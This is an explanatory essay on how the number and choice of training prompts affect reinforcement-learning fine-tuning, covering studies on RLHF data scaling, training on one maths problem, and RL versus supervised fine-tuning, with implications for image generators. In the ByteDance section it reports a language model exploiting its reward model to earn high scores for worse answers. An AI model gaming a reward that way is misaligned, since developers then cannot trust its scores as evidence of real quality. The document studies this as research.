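Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generalisation gap opens after 50 updates per prompt in the training set, and that errors in the reward model reduce picture quality after 3,000 updates, however many prompts there are. With 20 prompts, the gap opens first, at 1,000 updates. With 60 prompts, both problems begin at 3,000 updates, and increasing the set to 60,000 prompts would not make it safe to train past that point.

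Developers can decide when to stop pre-training by watching for a rise in loss on unseen pictures, which indicates overfitting. They need human raters or an independent measure to decide when to stop reward fine-tuning, because the reward on unseen prompts can keep rising throughout over-optimisation, as it did with ReFL.

### Five million more prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used far more prompts than any image experiment has. They trained one copy of a language model of about 25 billion parameters on one million prompts, and another on the same million plus five million new prompts. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, creative writing and other tasks. Both models scored 37.7 on the same tests. The run with six million prompts peaked after about 3,500 steps and then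 got worse.

The reward model compared each answer with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning problems and, for other tasks, the best of several answers from the model before reinforcement learning. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The model had exploited the reward more often in answers with higher scores.

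They then kept the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores after adjusting for subject, and added these to the original million. This combined set gave better results than the original million alone. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%, so adding half a million selected prompts helped more than adding all five million. On a model of about 150 billion parameters, adding the selected prompts raised the score on a harder set of tests from 34.0 to 35.1.

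Shen and colleagues conclude that low-scoring prompts are harder to exploit. However, low scores also mark prompts that the model handles poorly, and training on those may simply improve it more. The failure of the full six million prompts is less surprising given the length of training. A run of 4,000 steps would need 250 prompts per step to use a million prompts once. With fewer per step, even the smaller set would hardly have repeated any prompts, so adding five million more could change the mix of subjects but not the amount of repetition.

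The kind of reward affected how long training helped. On tasks with an exact check, such as running a program against tests, scores improved throughout the run. When the reward model compared answers with known solutions, scores improved for about 2,800 steps. When it had only the model's own best answers for comparison, scores improved for about 2,100 steps and then fell. The tasks also differed, so the reward may not be the only cause, but this order is what one would expect if errors in the reward limited how long training helped.

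Most rewards for image generators are like the last kind, with no correct picture to compare against, so choosing prompts on which the reward model is reliable would plausibly help more than adding prompts at random. But the ByteDance filter would need changes, because scores from ImageReward or PickScore are not strictly comparable between prompts. A low score might only reflect an unusual subject. Developers could generate a good reference picture for each prompt and measure how far a new picture's score exceeds the reference's score. They would still have to look at the pictures, because a high score could also mean the new picture is better.

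### One maths problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, provide the strongest evidence against the need for a broad training set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model specialised in mathematics, on a single geometry problem. At each step the model generated 1,024 answers and received a reward for each correct one. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 varied problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

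Before step 100, the model was already solving its single training problem almost every time, yet its average over six mathematics tests rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. It eventually overfitted, after answering the training problem more than a million times. Its answers to that problem became unreadable text in several languages with a correct solution mixed in, while its answers to other problems stayed normal and accurate.

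About three-quarters of the improvement came from presentation. Training on the 1,209 problems raised the MATH500 score to 65.0% even when the reward required only that the answer appear in the expected format, right or wrong. A larger version of the model improved from 51.0% to 75.4% without training when its prompt included one solved problem, while training on that problem brought it to 79.2%. The model evidently had most of the ability before training.

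The effect was weaker in some other models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long solutions, averaged 37.4% on the six tests before training. Training on one problem raised this to 44.3%, on 16 problems to 47.9% and on 1,209 to 49.1%, so 16 problems gave most of the benefit. With one problem, the model began to get worse after about 100 steps, but with four or 16 it kept improving for longer.

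The choice of problem also mattered, although most problems tried gave gains of around 30 points. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better than any single natural problem, and better than larger datasets on a range of reasoning tests.

An image generator also has much unused ability before fine-tuning, so a few prompts may be enough to bring out a style or a habit of following instructions. This fits the transfer seen after training on 45 animals.

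A reward for checkable answers has a safeguard that a preference score lacks. The training method scores each answer relative to its group of eight, as Flow-GRPO does with pictures. If all eight answers are correct, none is better than average and the reward stops changing the model. Wang and colleagues found that the later improvement depended partly on a separate loss term that encourages varied answers. Preference scores almost never tie exactly, and per-prompt normalisation magnifies small differences, so the reward keeps changing the model even when every picture is already good. This may be why Fan and colleagues' model, trained on one prompt without a KL penalty, ended up producing over-saturated green rabbits, while a language model could answer one problem a million times with little harm.

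Another of Wang and colleagues' tests shows how much the counterexample depends on a correct reward. They trained on a problem about wind pressure on a sail, and changed which answer earned the reward:

| Rewarded answer | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% |
| 12.8 (slightly wrong) | 74.8% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model can learn to give it) | 57.0% |
| A large number the model never guesses | 64.4% |

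A small error in the rewarded answer did no harm. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model could produce was worse than rewarding one it never produced, because the model learned to give the wrong answer. Errors in an image reward model are harmful in the same way whenever the generator can produce the images that the reward model overrates. That would make one-prompt training much riskier for images, even if the desired skill transferred just as well.

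### More answers to the same questions

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate stored answers, and varied the number of answers per question. Earlier researchers had found that only reinforcement learning carried over well to unfamiliar tasks. Hou and colleagues noticed that the comparison gave reinforcement learning far more data, since it generated eight answers per question while supervised fine-tuning usually had one.

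One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on roughly 15,000 correct answers, one per question, did about as well in mathematics but clearly worse on the other tasks. Increasing the number of correct answers to about 39,000, as many as reinforcement learning had used, almost eliminated the difference. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number of answers used in reinforcement learning, brought the two methods level. The questions came from the same collection throughout.

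Hou and colleagues suggest that the extra answers helped by including rare solution methods. A language model sorted the answers into 138 methods, and the larger datasets covered more of the uncommon ones. Models trained on those datasets also used uncommon methods more often on the other tasks and solved more questions with them. But this is a correlation, and larger datasets also differ in other ways.

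The study leaves diffusion models to future work, but it suggests that counting prompts understates the variety in reward fine-tuning. DDPO's run on 45 animals compared many pictures of each animal, with different poses, backgrounds and styles. This variety may be another reason the small prompt set transferred well. The benefit could be smaller for newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, whose pictures of a single prompt are much more alike, and it would shrink further as reward training makes them even more alike.
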